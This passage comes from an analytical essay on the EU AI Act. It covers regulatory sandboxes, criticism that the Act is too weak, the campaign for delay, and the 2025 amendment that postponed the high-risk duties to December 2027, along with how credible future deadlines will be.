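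The best evidence that sandboxes can help comes from British finance. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that financial start-ups that entered the UK regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than similar firms that had not. Investors seem to have taken admission as a sign that a product was legal and worth backing. But regulators also choose promising applicants, so some of those firms might have attracted money anyway. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing firms that entered at different times.

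The benefit may be smaller for AI. Many financial firms need a licence before they can serve anyone, and the British sandbox gave them limited permission to start. Most AI companies need no such permission. An AI sandbox mainly offers advice, protection from fines and documents a company can later use to show that it complies. These are worth little until the high-risk duties apply, so uptake before December 2027 will be weak evidence of whether sandboxes work.

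A lack of expertise is another limit. The Act requires authorities to have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Garicano reports that even EU institutions have had trouble staffing their AI offices. An authority that cannot find such people will give poor advice, and a company that follows that advice may still face doubts from customers or a stricter authority elsewhere.

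### The objection that the Act is too weak

Companies complain about the Act's burden, while legal scholars Karen Yeung and Nathalie Smuha argue in a Cambridge handbook chapter that it may protect people far less than it promises. Their main reason is that many of its central provisions leave crucial regulatory decisions to AI providers, without adequate oversight or ways for people to obtain redress.

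Under the Act's risk management duty, a provider of hiring software has to identify the risks to applicants' rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An engineer can test whether a brake works, but how much unfairness to applicants is acceptable is a political and moral question. The company that profits from the software answers it first, and that answer may be final unless an authority later reviews the file.

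Technical standards could limit this freedom by setting precise requirements. But private standards bodies write them, and companies can afford to send more experts to the meetings than a group representing job applicants can. A standard can also require a company to have a procedure for measuring bias without setting a limit on how much bias is acceptable. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the authorities have to prove that it doesn't.

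People harmed by an AI system can complain to an authority and, for some high-risk decisions, ask for an explanation, but the AI Act gives them no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and would first have to suspect that the software was unfair.

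This criticism and the complaint about costs can both be true. A company might spend €200,000 on documents nobody reads without changing its product, which would make the Act both expensive and weak. Meyers and de Streel warned that loose rules can have this effect.

Yeung and Smuha's prediction is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it, because no provider has yet had to complete a high-risk assessment. If outside inspectors had to approve every hiring or grading program instead, products would wait for the few inspectors who understand them, and small firms would pay fees they can hardly afford. Random checks of self-assessments, with published results, would cost less and give companies a reason to be honest, but their effect would depend on the national authorities that governments have been slow to set up.

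### How the pressure for delay grew

The high-risk duties depended on technical standards. The Commission had asked European standards bodies to finish these by April 2025, more than a year before the duties were due to start. The bodies missed that deadline, so companies faced the prospect of obeying requirements that nobody had yet translated into technical terms.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Regnier replied for the Commission that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. Denmark and several other governments nevertheless supported a delay.

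In September Mario Draghi joined them. He accepted the rules that already applied, but wanted the EU to suspend the high-risk stage "until we better understand its drawbacks". He also proposed judging models by their actual capabilities and demonstrated risks. Suspending a rule, however, prevents anyone from observing its drawbacks. A pause could have produced better information only if authorities had used it to test the duties in sandboxes or with volunteers.

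One critic was Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the drafting of the Act at the Commission. In an interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that September, which Silicon Continent quotes, he blamed "alarmism and time pressure" for the law's faults. When ChatGPT appeared, national governments were a week from finalising their position on the draft. Lawmakers then added rules for general-purpose models to a law built around particular uses, without adapting the rest of it, because they wanted to finish before their terms ended in 2024. Mazzini now wanted to stop the Act and undo what already applied, or change it substantially. He thought closing specific gaps in existing law would have been better.

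Mazzini knew the law better than almost anyone and had no obvious interest in criticising their own work. But Mazzini's account explains only part of the trouble. Erixon also sees big problems in the Act's basic legal concepts. Garicano points out that the high-risk categories, which Draghi wanted to suspend, were in the draft before ChatGPT was released. So far, the rules added in a hurry are the ones the EU has started enforcing on schedule.

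Closing specific gaps would have meant separate changes to the laws on employment, credit, education and policing, each with its own definitions. This might have produced clearer duties for each use, but a company selling one system for several purposes would have had to follow several laws.

Erixon rejected a simple pause because it "does not mean improving" the Act. Erixon thought that giving authorities time to explain the rules and reassuring investors were good reasons for a pause, but that a year or two would be too short for either. Garicano doubted that Brussels could change course at all, because the EU has little money to spend, so its officials and legislators advance their careers by passing laws, and because the people who negotiated a law do not like to admit that it was a mistake.

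Two months later the Commission did propose a delay. Garicano was wrong about the dates but closer to right about the substance, which lawmakers mostly left unchanged.

### What the amendment changed

Under the November 2025 proposal, high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and guidance existed, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies would not have had to comply before they knew how, but they would have had to plan around a Commission announcement that might give them only six months' warning. Lawmakers chose the fixed date instead.

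In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland warned that adding new bans to the amendment could slow the negotiations and make the rules less predictable, and that companies needed notice well before August 2026. The amendment entered into force only in late July, days before the duties it postponed would have begun, so careful companies had to prepare for the original deadline anyway.

| What happened | Provisions |
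|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, by 16 months to December 2027; high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, by 12 months to August 2028; marking duty for generative systems already on sale, by four months to December 2026 |
| Narrowed | Machinery no longer falls directly under the high-risk duties |
| Added | Ban on nudification and child sexual abuse material; wider powers for the AI Office |
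| Kept | The first eight bans; the duties for general-purpose models; the main high-risk requirements |

The amendment moves AI in machinery to a different law rather than only delaying the Act's requirements. A forklift's AI braking system, for example, would have had to meet the Act's requirements on data, records and human oversight. It now falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements there. Lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. This may help companies like the manufacturer that abandoned its camera for telling animals from people near dangerous machines.

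### A compromise with few admirers

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act too demanding, particularly for high-risk systems, and had hoped the amendment would fix this. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time. This is accurate for most Annex III uses. A company that sells hiring software will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. It is less accurate for machinery, because the duties there have moved to another law and nobody knows exactly what they will be.

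European trade unions object to that uncertainty. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the software failed. They blame lobbying by the machinery industry for the change. They also reject the argument that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one.

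Ståhl and Romani are right about standards, but workers have not lost a protection they already had. The duties for AI in machinery had not started, and under the new timetable they would not have started before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in the Act. Manufacturers must still make their machines safe, and the Machinery Regulation requires an outside check for certain safety components that use machine learning. Workers will be worse off if the Commission misses its deadline or leaves something out, so Ståhl and Romani ask for a timetable with clear milestones, which would cost manufacturers nothing and help them plan.

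Industry is dissatisfied for the opposite reason. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade associations about the EU's simplification programme, and many called it too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules but poor at removing them. These complaints cover around a dozen bills on subjects from farming to defence, so they are weak evidence about the AI amendment in particular. Digital rights groups think the programme goes too far.

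Both sides are unhappy, but that does not mean lawmakers found the right balance. A delay can leave companies with the cost they dislike and make workers wait longer for the protection they want.

### Will companies believe the next deadline?

A rule can change what companies build before it applies, if they expect it to apply. In the earlier example, product A earned 10, product B earned 8, and a cost of 3 on A made the company switch to B. Suppose the company must choose before the rule starts, and thinks the rule will take effect with probability *q*. It then expects to earn 10 − 3*q* from A, which is less than 8 only if *q* is above two thirds. Under the same law, a company that is certain the rule will take effect switches to B, while one that thinks the chance is 60% stays with A, the harmful product.

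Postponement lowers that probability, and it also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage. By the 2021 study's figures, a company of 100 people would spend €71,400 a year maintaining its quality management system. If it had the system ready for August 2026, it will have spent about €95,000 on maintenance by December 2027, while a rival that waited will have spent nothing. Some of the early work may still pay off through better products or customers' trust. But both companies will have seen that waiting saved money, which gives them a reason to wait when the EU announces its next deadline.

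The exemption for systems already on the market gives companies another reason to wait. So does the Commission's reversal on a delay. It ruled out a pause in July 2025 but proposed one in November, so companies now have reason to doubt any official who insists that December 2027 is final.

Even someone concerned about the Act's credibility could defend the delay. If the duties had started in August 2026 without standards, guidelines or, in most countries, enforcement authorities, companies could not have been sure how to comply, and governments could hardly have punished them. Companies might have learned to ignore the Act, much as websites did with parts of Europe's earlier privacy rules. The delay may therefore steer companies better, provided authorities enforce the later date.

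It should become clearer during 2027 whether the EU has gained that advantage. If the standards and final guidelines appear early in the year and the remaining governments set up their authorities, a company that sells grading software will have good reason to redesign it in time. If the standards and guidelines are late again, companies can repeat the argument for a pause that succeeded in 2025, and those that expect it to succeed again will have little reason to start redesigning their products.
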